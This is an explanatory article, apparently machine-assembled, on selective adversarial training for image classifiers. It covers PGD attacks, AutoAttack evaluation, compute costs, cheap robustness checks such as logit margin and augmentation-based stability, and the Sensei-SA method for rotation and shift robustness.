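# Selective adversarial training: choosing which training points to attack

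## What does adversarial training cost, and what would selection change?

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small hostile changes to an input do not change its answer. During training, a program searches for such changes to the training examples, and the network learns from the altered examples. The search takes a lot of computation, and the standard method runs it on every example each time that example is used. Selective adversarial training runs the search on only some of the examples.

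Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score, or logit, for each class; the class with the highest score is its prediction. The scores depend on the classifier's weights, often millions of numbers, which are learned in training. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, and training gradually lowers that loss. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples (a minibatch) and computes their loss in a forward pass through the network. It then computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight (the gradient) in a backward pass, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. One run through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually lasts many epochs.

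An attacker can use the same method with the weights held fixed to calculate how the loss changes with each pixel. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took the sign of that gradient and added a very small multiple of it to a photograph. The change was imperceptible, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave the photograph a different label. The label changes from "panda" to "gibbon" in the illustration reprinted in a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). A network of another design misclassified 89.4% of the images produced this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong.

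### The objective and the attack

The limit on the attacker's changes is the perturbation budget, ε. For images, it is usually measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. A common budget there is 8/255, which means the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, so the permitted inputs form a box around each image.

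Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim of training as a min-max problem. Over a training set of n points it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x and y for an image and its label, δ for the change to the image, and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted change to each image that increases the loss most. Training is the outer minimum, which looks for weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses over the images.

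The loss has many separate peaks inside the box, so an attacker normally only approximates the highest one. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss despite its name. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) and *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) both use PGD for training on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and K = 10 steps. With these settings, the attack on one image goes as follows, in brightness levels.

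1. Add a random amount between −8 and +8 to every pixel value. (Some versions start from the unchanged image.)
2. Run the image forward through the network and then backward, to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Raise by 2 levels every value whose gradient is positive, and lower by 2 every value whose gradient is negative. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Pull any value that now lies more than 8 levels from its original back to the edge of the box, and keep every value between 0 and 255. This is the projection.
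5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken ten steps, then train on the result under the original label.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

Consider a pixel whose original value is 100, which the attack starts at 105, and whose gradient stays positive. The first step moves it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection cuts to 108, where it stays. The box is 16 levels wide and ten steps can cover 20, so the attack can reach any corner from any starting point.

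Whether PGD gets near the worst point has to be tested empirically. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. For the outer problem, they updated the weights on the attacked image as if it were an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, so the evidence for the shortcut is that the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

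### Measuring the result

Two numbers describe the trained model. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a named attack has changed each of them within the budget. For M test images, with ŷ for the predicted label and **1**[·] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

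$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\right]$$

Clean accuracy is the accuracy when every δ is zero. Ordinary training can produce a network with high clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy. In experiments by Asante and colleagues, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 83.46% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% against a 50-step PGD attack.

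Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so a reported figure needs to name the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against 7 steps of PGD, and it kept 50.0% accuracy under a 7-step attack but 45.8% under 20 steps. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so any robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Adversarial training also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

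The attack used in training is an especially poor test of robustness, since the model has adapted to it throughout training. At large budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to PGD. PGD can also fail as a test, which *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes partly to its fixed step size and partly to the usual cross-entropy loss. When the model is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow and the model looks robust. One published CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved PGD that still used this loss, but only 40.22% once Croce and Hein added other attacks.

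Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning:

- a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss;
- the same variant with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's own paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Plain adversarial training held up fairly well, with the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it has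 since become the common standard. By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard had used it to score more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). AutoAttack is far too slow to train with, because an image that survives all four attacks goes through some 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 random queries, compared with ten steps in training.

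### Counting the cost

One unit of compute here is one forward and one backward pass for one example. Ordinary training takes 1 unit per example per epoch. Adversarial training with K PGD steps takes K + 1 units, one for each step and one for the weight update on the attacked image, or 11 when K = 10. An epoch over CIFAR-10 then takes 550,000 units instead of 50,000. The next epoch takes just as many, because the weights have changed and the old perturbations no longer target the model's weak points.

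*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives nearly the same estimate: PGD training takes "roughly N times" as much computation as ordinary training, where N is the number of steps, usually between 7 and 20.

Wall-clock time grows by less. Asante and colleagues timed both kinds of training on a single graphics processor, using the same network throughout. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet-200 has 100,000 training images in 200 classes.

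| Dataset | Ordinary training (minutes) | Full adversarial training (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.25 | 18.73 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.07 | 36.63 | 4.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-200 | 64.68 | 230.21 | 3.6 |

All three ratios are well below 11. The count of passes leaves out work that both kinds of training share, such as loading and preparing images, which probably explains some of the gap. It is also unclear why ordinary training took more than twice as long on one CIFAR set as on the other, since the two have equal numbers of training images. The count of passes doesn't depend on the machine, but a saving in passes will not produce an equal saving in minutes.

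### Rotations, shifts and other natural variants

The neighbourhood around an image can be defined by changes such as camera tilt or lighting, rather than by a box of pixel changes. These can make a model fail with no attacker present. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) shows a traffic sign that a network reads correctly until the image is rotated by one degree. The paper defines the neighbourhood by ranges of image operations: rotation by up to 30 degrees either way, shifts of up to 10% of the image size, and modest shear, zoom, brightness and contrast changes. Robust accuracy here means the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every transformation in the test set. The paper's 15 ordinarily trained models averaged 91.63% accuracy on unchanged test images and 4.84% robust accuracy when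 the transformations were limited to rotation, shift and shear.

The min-max objective still applies, with the set of variants in place of the box, but PGD works poorly here. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared ways of finding the worst rotation and shift for a standard CIFAR-10 model with 92.62% clean accuracy. A 200-step gradient attack lowered accuracy to 62.69%, taking the worst of ten random variants lowered it to 20.13%, and searching a grid of 775 combinations lowered it to 2.80%. Their plots of the loss against angle and shift showed many low local peaks, where gradient ascent gets stuck. Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, also found grid search the strongest attack, and a finer grid of 7,500 transformations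 lowered accuracy only slightly further.

Three parameters are few enough to search, but searching a full grid for every image in every epoch would multiply training time by roughly the number of grid points. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random variants of each image. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each in ordinary training, so training takes roughly six times as long. Gao and colleagues use a genetic search, which generates new variants from the worst ones of the previous epoch.

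Robustness to one neighbourhood is weak evidence of robustness to another. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model against pixel changes, and its accuracy was 6.02% under their grid of rotations and shifts. A finding that a point is robust therefore applies only to the neighbourhood tested.

### Selecting the points to attack

Full adversarial training uses the same amount of computation on every image. Ye and colleagues argue that attacking many of these images helps little, because the model already classifies them correctly and confidently. The training objective partly supports this. If the model is confidently right everywhere in the box around an image, even the largest loss in the box is small, and its gradient is usually small too. Ten attack steps then produce a weight update similar to the one the unchanged image would have given.

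Asante and colleagues define selective adversarial training in terms of the minibatch. The training program picks a subset of the images in each minibatch, attacks them, and trains on the attacked images and the remaining unchanged ones. Full adversarial training attacks the whole minibatch, so training is selective only when the subset is smaller. The fraction attacked is the selection share, ρ. Ye and colleagues mostly use 0.25, and Asante and colleagues use 0.2 or 0.3.

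With K = 10, a minibatch of 100 images takes 1,100 units of computation under full adversarial training and 350 with a selection share of 0.25, not counting the computation needed to choose which images to attack.

Weakening the attack on every image also reduces computation. Cutting the number of attack steps, K, from 10 to 4 brings the total to 500 units, and single-step attacks reduce it further. However, this still spends computation on images where an attack doesn't help, and images that need a strong attack no longer get one. Some methods fall between this approach and selection because they vary the number of steps from image to image, as Hua and colleagues do. In strict selection, each image gets either K steps or none.

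*Weighting the losses* means attacking all 100 images and then counting some more than others in the average. This may well change what the model learns, but the total stays at 1,100 because the attacks have already run by the time the weights apply.

Deleting 75 of the 100 images and training on the other 25, all attacked, takes 275 units, slightly less than selection. But the model learns nothing from a deleted image, not even its correct label. With selection, the model still trains on the images that aren't chosen, at 1 unit per epoch each, and the program can attack them again later if the model stops being robust around them.

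## How can a training method check whether a model is robust around a point?

Skipping the attack on an image loses little if the model already gives the right label everywhere in the box around it. This property is local robustness. For an image x with correct label y and a budget ε, the model is locally robust at x when

$$\hat y(x+\delta)=y\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

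A robustness check is any procedure that decides during training, exactly or approximately, whether an image meets this condition. Robust accuracy can't replace such a check because a robust accuracy of 50%, for example, doesn't identify which half of the images to attack.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, use a slightly different definition, which requires only that the prediction stay the same across the box. An image that the model mislabels everywhere in the box would count as robust for them. For images that the model classifies correctly, the two definitions agree. The robust radius is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction:

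$$r(x)=\inf\{\|\delta\|_\infty:\ \hat y(x+\delta)\neq\hat y(x)\}$$

A correctly classified image is locally robust if its radius is larger than ε. Computing the radius exactly for a deep network is intractable in general, so training methods need a faster check. For a linear model, the radius has a simple formula, which shows what a faster check has to estimate.

### The exact radius of a linear model

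The logit margin M(x) is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. In a linear model with two classes, it is w·x + b, where w is the difference between the weights of the two classes. A change δ alters the margin by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. To lower the margin as far as possible, the attacker moves every pixel value by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin for each pixel value. The worst margin in the box and the robust radius are therefore

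$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}M(x+\delta)=M(x)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|,\qquad r(x)=\frac{M(x)}{\sum_i|w_i|}$$

Suppose an image has three pixels, with values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, and a model has weights 3, −2 and 1 and b = −1.2. The margin is 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.3. The absolute weights add up to 6, so the radius is 0.3/6 = 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness levels out of 255. Moving the pixels to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.35 brings the margin to zero. The model is therefore robust here at a budget of 8/255 but not at 16/255.

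A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Even if the average absolute weight is only 0.01, the absolute weights add up to about 31, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can reduce the margin by almost 1.

With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest of the distances to the wrong classes, each computed with its own difference of weights. If the budget uses another norm, the formula from Ngnawé and colleagues divides by the dual norm of w. For Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the ordinary length of w.

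In a neural network, the slope varies from place to place. Replacing w with the gradient of the margin therefore gives an estimate of the radius, which is reliable only if the slope stays roughly constant across the box. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, repeats this estimate. According to *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), it treats the network as linear, moves towards the estimated boundary, and repeats the process from the new point. Each repetition requires more backward passes.

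### Proof, attack and random samples

Only formal verification can prove a network robust at a point. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 verification competition, computes linear bounds on each layer's output as the input ranges over the box. If the lower bound on the margin is above zero for every wrong class, the proof is complete. If the bound is too loose, the program splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and bounds each one separately. It continues until it has settled every case or runs out of time.

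This is far too slow for a training step. In the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, each check could take up to 100 seconds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, also report 60,000 checks on six networks trained to be certifiable. With 1,000 seconds for each check, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of them unsettled, including 14.33% of the checks on one network. Even at one second per image, checking the CIFAR-10 training set once would take almost 14 hours, more than 40 times as long as the whole run of full adversarial training that Asante and colleagues timed. Some verifiers save time by stopping at the first bound, and these never certify a vulnerable image but fail to certify many robust ones.

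A PGD attack can disprove robustness around a point but can't prove it. If the attack succeeds, it finds an input in the box that the model mislabels. Even a one-step attack can do this. If an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gives the example of defensive distillation, a defence that seemed to hold attackers to a 0.5% success rate until a stronger attack succeeded every time. One benchmark in the 2026 competition has counterexamples planted where PGD has difficulty finding them, to catch verifiers that issue false proofs.

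Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, use a measure of how far an attack still has to climb. With x′ for the attacked image and g for the gradient of the loss there, it is

$$c(x')=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x'-x,\;g\rangle$$

A training method can compute the most that the loss could still rise within the box if the gradient stayed constant. This value is zero when the attack has pushed every pixel value to the edge of the box in the gradient's direction. A value near zero means that the attack has reached a local maximum of the loss, though the box may contain a higher one.

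PGD also takes too much computation to use as a check, because this is the computation that selection was supposed to save. Little of it is wasted on a vulnerable image, since the training program can train on the adversarial example that the attack found. But on a robust image the attack runs to the end and finds nothing, so the computation is wasted on the images that selection is meant to skip.

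Random sampling takes less computation per trial. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, suggest drawing m points uniformly from the neighbourhood and testing whether the model labels them all correctly. One wrong label disproves robustness, but m correct labels are weak evidence for it when the neighbourhood has thousands of dimensions. For example, suppose all 3,072 weights of the linear model have the same absolute value, a. The worst change in the box lowers the margin by 3,072aε, but the effects of uniform random changes mostly cancel out, with a standard deviation of only 32aε. Random samples would therefore almost never reveal an error that requires lowering the margin by even a tenth of the worst-case amount.

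Sampling works much better for rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that ten random variants per image were enough to expose most of a standard model's weaknesses.

### Readings at the unchanged image

The cheapest checks use only the logits for the unchanged image. They take one forward pass, which some training methods run anyway. Most of them start from the softmax probabilities, which turn the logits f₁ to f_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

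$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Four readings are common:

- The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. It is near zero when the model is confidently right.
- The logit margin, M, is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.
- Predictive entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.
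- Signed prediction variance, used by Hua and colleagues, is the variance of the K probabilities, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Confident predictions have a high variance.

The table gives all four readings for three images in a problem with three classes.

| Logits | Correct class | Loss | Margin | Entropy | Signed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
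| 4, 1, 0 | first | 0.07 | 3.0 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
| 1.2, 1, 0 | first | 0.75 | 0.2 | 1.00 | +0.02 |
| 4, 1, 0 | second | 3.07 | −3.0 | 0.27 | −0.18 |

Entropy doesn't use the label, so it is the same in the first and last rows and, unlike the other readings, can't distinguish a confident right answer from a confident error. An image that the model already misclassifies is not locally robust and needs no further check. It is harder to tell robust images from boundary examples, which the model classifies correctly but misclassifies when attacked.

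Other measures use the gradient with respect to the image and so need a backward pass as well. *OTI* (2026) describes one that counts the gradient entries close to zero.

To decide whether a point counts as robust, a method needs a threshold for its measurement. The simplest is a fixed threshold, as in Sensei-SA, the selective method of Gao and colleagues, which treats a loss below a set value as a sign of robustness. Hua and colleagues instead estimate what share of the images is robust, using a moving average of robust accuracy in recent minibatches. They multiply this share by a safety factor, 0.8 in their main experiments, and count that fraction of the images as robust, starting from the highest signed variance. If recent robust accuracy is 50%, the top 40% count as robust. They use the safety factor because the signed variances of robust images and boundary examples overlap. They found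 that the loss and the size of the gradient worked about as well as signed variance.

Any threshold on such a reading can lead to two errors. The method may judge a vulnerable point to be robust, which leaves the weakness untrained at least until a later check catches it. It may also judge a robust point to be vulnerable, which wastes an attack but does no other obvious harm. A more cautious threshold leads to more wasted attacks but fewer missed weaknesses.

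| Check | Added work per image | If the verdict is "vulnerable" | If the verdict is "robust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | up to 1,000 seconds or more | certain, given a counterexample | certain |
| PGD with 10 steps | 10 units and a forward pass | certain | unproven |
| m random samples | m forward passes | certain | weak evidence in a pixel box |
| Loss, margin, entropy or signed variance | at most one forward pass | an estimate | an estimate |

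### A confident prediction on a steep slope

The linear formula divides the margin by the slope, and none of the four readings measures the slope. Asante and colleagues turn this gap into a theorem. They measure steepness by the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the logits per unit of change in the input, taken over all pairs of points within a distance r of x:

$$L_x(r)=\sup_{x_1\neq x_2\in B_r(x)}\frac{\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|}{\|x_1-x_2\|}$$

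According to the theorem, a classifier can have a point where the margin is arbitrarily large, the loss is arbitrarily small and the steepness is arbitrarily great.

The proof constructs such a classifier with two classes, whose logits are A − nt and 0, where t is the distance moved in one chosen direction. Suppose t is the change in a single pixel on a scale of 0 to 1, with A = 8 and n = 1,000. At the unchanged image, the margin is 8, the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁸), or about 0.0003, the entropy is 0.003, and the signed variance is 0.2497 out of a possible 0.25. All four values suggest a very safe image, but the logits are equal at t = 0.008, and the label flips beyond that. That change is about two brightness levels in one pixel, well inside the budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

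The classifier is linear, so the earlier formula gives the same result, 8/1,000 = 0.008. With n = 10 instead of 1,000, all four readings would be identical and the radius would be 0.8.

One backward pass would reveal the problem in this example if it computed the gradient of the margin. The gradient of the loss is misleading because the loss is nearly flat where the model is confident, and here that gradient is only 0.34. A classifier with logits 1 − 10t and 0 has a larger loss gradient, 2.7, even though its radius is 0.1 and it is robust at 8/255. The gradient of the margin can also fail. If the first logit stays at 8 until t = 0.004 and then falls at a rate of 1,000, the label flips at t = 0.012, but the gradient at the image is zero.

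The theorem proves that such classifiers exist, but it doesn't establish how often trained networks behave this way. It also concerns steepness rather than vulnerability, and a steep point can be safe. For example, with logits 80 − 1,000t and 0, the Lipschitz constant is the same as before, but the radius is 0.08.

### How well the margin works in practice

Ngnawé and colleagues measured how closely the logit margin tracks the robust radius in 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They estimated the radius of each of the 10,000 test images with FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. They ranked the images by margin and by radius, and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair of images and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between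 0.68 and 0.85 in 30 of the networks. A value of 0.75 means the rankings agree on roughly seven pairs out of eight.

They also counted both errors at a budget of 8/255. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the vulnerable images, the margin wrongly flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust images in those 30 networks and about 83% in the other two. For fully trained models, then, hidden steep slopes seem to be the exception, and the margin is a much better check than the theorem alone suggests.

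Suppose that half of 10,000 images are vulnerable, and that the margin misses 5% of the vulnerable images and wrongly flags 20% of the robust ones. The program then attacks 4,750 vulnerable images and 1,000 robust ones, so the selection share is 57.5%. A method that attacks only 25% of the images would leave at least half of the vulnerable ones unattacked, however good its check was.

The threshold must be set separately for each model. The margin needed to catch 95% of vulnerable images was 1.42 in one network and 11.04 in another. Ngnawé and colleagues show that attacking a random sample of 500 images is enough to calibrate the threshold for one network and estimate its robust accuracy. A training program could repeat this calibration periodically with little extra computation.

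It is less clear that the margin works this well midway through training. The experiments used test images and finished weights, and the radii came from an attack, which can overestimate them. The two networks where the margin failed were trained with methods that increase the distance from individual points to the boundary. Selective training also treats points unequally, so the relation between margin and radius might be weaker there too. For those two networks, a small additional network trained on 5,000 images with known radii reduced false alarms from about 83% to 51% and 33%. It used the original network's internal features, which apparently contained information about the radius that was missing from the logits.

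### Probing the neighbourhood with an altered copy

Asante and colleagues respond to their theorem by testing a second point near the image. Their program makes an altered copy x̃ that keeps the same label, runs both versions through the network, and divides the change in the logits by the change in the image:

$$s(x)=\frac{\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|_2}{\|x-\tilde x\|_2+\eta}$$

The small constant η prevents division by zero. The result is called augmentation-based local stability, although a high score means instability. Computing it takes one more forward pass than a measurement at the unchanged image. By a second theorem, the score can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant L_x(ε) if x̃ lies within the ball of radius ε around x, because the constant is the maximum over all pairs of points in the ball, and x and x̃ are one such pair.

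Under that condition, a high score proves that the network is at least that steep somewhere in the ball. The network may still be steep when the score is low, because the copy tests only one direction. In the example with logits 8 − 1,000t and 0, a copy that changes only other pixels gets a score of zero.

The condition rarely holds. The altered copies come from horizontal flips, shifted crops, changes of shape and random erasing. A shift that moves a dark edge with value 30 onto a light area with value 200 changes a pixel by 170 levels, but the budget is only 8. A flip stays inside the box only if every pixel is within 8 levels of its mirror image, and almost no photographs are that symmetrical.

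Erasing also moves the image far in Euclidean distance, which the score uses. Every point in the ℓ∞ box is within 1.74 of the original image, but erasing an 8×8-pixel patch moves the image by 6.9 if each value in the patch changes by 0.5.

Outside the ball, the bound no longer applies, and the score can be too high or too low. A network that is flat across the box but changes sharply beyond it gets a high score despite being locally robust. A steep drop near the image can also get a low score, because the score averages the change over a long distance. For example, if the first logit falls from 8 to −8 by t = 0.016 and stays there, a copy at t = 0.5 has a score of about 32, although the slope near the image is 1,000.

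The score also leaves out the margin. The classifiers with logits 8 − 1,000t and 80 − 1,000t get the same score from the same copy, but only the second is robust at 8/255. If L is the greatest rate at which the margin M can change in the ball, the model is robust whenever M is greater than Lε, so a check needs both M and L. Computing L exactly isn't practical. Ngnawé and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can compute it, and CLEVER, which estimates it from random samples, still takes a lot of computation.

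The score measures how strongly the model reacts to flips, crops and erasing. This may well be related to the model's weakness under pixel attacks, but the second theorem doesn't establish the link, so it can't explain the training results that Asante and colleagues report. They use the score only to rank images within a minibatch, so they don't need a fixed threshold. A threshold would be hard to set because the median score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.179 at epoch 8 to 0.239 at epoch 16.

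### Does one radius suit every point?

All of these checks use a budget ε chosen in advance, and most methods use the same ε for every image. Chowdhury and Urner argue that a single radius can conflict with the data. If two points with different labels are less than 2ε apart, their neighbourhoods overlap, and no classifier can be right throughout both. They also construct a distribution where a radius only slightly too large makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

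A radius that is too small for part of the data can instead leave the boundary closer to those points than it needs to be. One of their examples has four points in a plane. The two on the left, at heights 0.9 and 1.1, have different labels, and so do the two on the right, at heights 0.9 and 2. The left pair allows a radius of at most 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is at least that far from all four points, but it is only 0.1 from the lower right point, when it could have been 0.55 away.

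The alternative sets a separate radius for each point, equal to a fraction c of the distance to the nearest point with a different label. With c = 1/2, the left points get a radius of 0.1 and the right points 0.55. Neighbourhoods with different labels never overlap as long as c is at most 1/2. The support for this rule is mostly theoretical. It consists of a proof that simple nearest-neighbour classification still converges to the right answer when trained on samples from these neighbourhoods, and illustrative experiments on synthetic data. The pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs may be a poor guide to how much either can change before its label is wrong.

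The rule sets the radius a model should achieve, which is separate from the radius it has. MMA training, a method from 2020, measures the current model's radius by searching for the smallest change to each image that makes the model fail. Hua and colleagues point out that this requires a bisection search that takes a lot of computation. Distances between training points take less computation because they don't depend on the model's weights and can be computed once, before training. The training method still has to check whether the current model meets each radius.

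## How does skipping points that are already robust work?

Sensei-SA (selective augmentation), the selective method of Gao and colleagues, records whether each training image is robust and searches for a damaging variant only of those that are not. Sensei, the same method without the skipping, runs the search on every image in every epoch after the first. Both target natural variants such as rotations and shifts, so the compute-heavy step is a search through image transformations instead of PGD.

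### One generation of search per epoch

The program represents a variant as a list of settings, one for each image operation. With operations t₁ to t_k and settings v₁ to v_k, the variant of an image x is

$$x'=t_k\big(v_k,\ldots t_2(v_2,\,t_1(v_1,x))\ldots\big)$$

For example, the list (12, −2, 0.05) could mean a rotation by 12 degrees, a shift of two pixels to the left and a shear by a factor of 0.05. The program searches for the list that gives the highest loss within the allowed ranges. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a small population of candidates, makes new ones from them and retains those with the highest loss. The search goes as follows for each image.

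1. In the first epoch, the program trains on the unchanged image and fills the population with random lists.
2. In each later epoch, it generates new lists until it has ten valid ones. Mutation copies a list and changes one setting at random, such as the rotation from 12 to 25 degrees. Crossover joins the first part of one list to the rest of another, so (12, −2, 0.05) and (−20, 3, −0.08), cut after the first setting, give (12, 3, −0.08). A fixed probability decides between the two, and a list with a setting outside its range doesn't count.
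3. It applies each list to the original image. Starting from the original every time keeps the changes from piling up over the epochs.
4. It runs the ten variants through the network and records their losses. The variant with the highest loss replaces the image in this epoch's training, and the lists with the highest losses form the next population.

A genetic algorithm normally runs for many generations. Sensei runs one per epoch, so the search takes ten forward passes per image. Worst-of-10, Engstrom and colleagues' method of training on the worst of ten random variants, takes the same number. Worst-of-10 starts afresh each time, while Sensei builds on the variants it found in the previous epoch. Reusing variants can help only if those that were hard for the old weights are usually still hard for the new ones.

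The training losses suggest that Sensei's search finds variants at least as hard for the network as those Worst-of-10 finds. Gao and colleagues plot the losses for two networks, and in both, Sensei's start level with Worst-of-10's and soon exceed them. But by then the two methods have produced different networks, so a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean that the search found harder variants. Robust accuracy is better evidence. With rotation, shift and shear, Sensei averaged 79.89% over 15 networks, compared with 75.33% for Worst-of-10 and 65.75% for training on a single random variant of each image. The network-by-network results on Gao and colleagues' project page show Sensei ahead of Worst-of-10 on all 15, by 1.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

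Adding zoom, brightness and contrast widened the gap. Over 13 networks, Sensei averaged 65.99% and Worst-of-10 averaged 59.38%. This fits the idea that a guided search matters more when there are more combinations to search. Clean accuracy rose on four of the five datasets, for example from 87.98% to 90.93% on CIFAR-10, and fell on Fashion-MNIST, from 92.77% to 89.53%. Training against pixel changes, by contrast, usually lowers clean accuracy.

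Gao and colleagues used loss to measure how damaging a variant is, but they also tried neuron coverage, which measures how much of the network an input activates. Robust accuracy stayed within a point on four datasets and fell by three points on the fifth, but training took 50% longer.

### One image over six epochs

Sensei-SA gives each image a yes-or-no marker for whether the network currently counts as robust on that image. All markers start at "no". The table follows one image through the published algorithm, with invented losses and a threshold of 0.001. In a real run, the network would take far longer to reach such low losses.

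| Epoch | What the program does | Loss found | Marker afterwards | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trains on the unchanged image | none | no | 0 |
| 2 | searches ten variants | 1.9 at worst | no | 10 |
| 3 | searches ten variants | 0.0008 at worst | yes | 10 |
| 4 | skips the search, rechecks one variant | 0.0005 | yes | 1 |
| 5 | skips the search, rechecks one variant | 0.004 | no | 1 |
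| 6 | searches ten variants | 0.03 at worst | no | 10 |

The robustness check in epoch 3 takes no extra forward passes, because the search has already computed the ten losses. Since that search is already done, the program trains on the worst of the ten variants as usual, and skipping first saves computation in epoch 4.

From then on, the program only rechecks the image, testing a single variant. In the pseudocode, the variant chosen by the search overwrites the stored image, so in epochs 4 and 5 the program rechecks the worst variant from epoch 3 and keeps training on it. When the recheck fails in epoch 5, the pseudocode changes the marker but still moves on to the next image, so the search resumes in epoch 6, starting from the population saved in epoch 3.

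After skipping a point, the program has to resume the search when the loss rises above the threshold, as Gao and colleagues' own definition of robustness implies. They write instead that it resumes when the loss is below the threshold. But a loss below the threshold is the reason for skipping, so the program would go back to searching at once and save almost nothing. Saha, Gao and colleagues (2020) state the test correctly in *Training Time Reduction in Automatic Data Augmentation*, a patent application that Fujitsu filed in 2019. There, a point is robust if the highest loss among its variants is below the threshold, and not robust otherwise.

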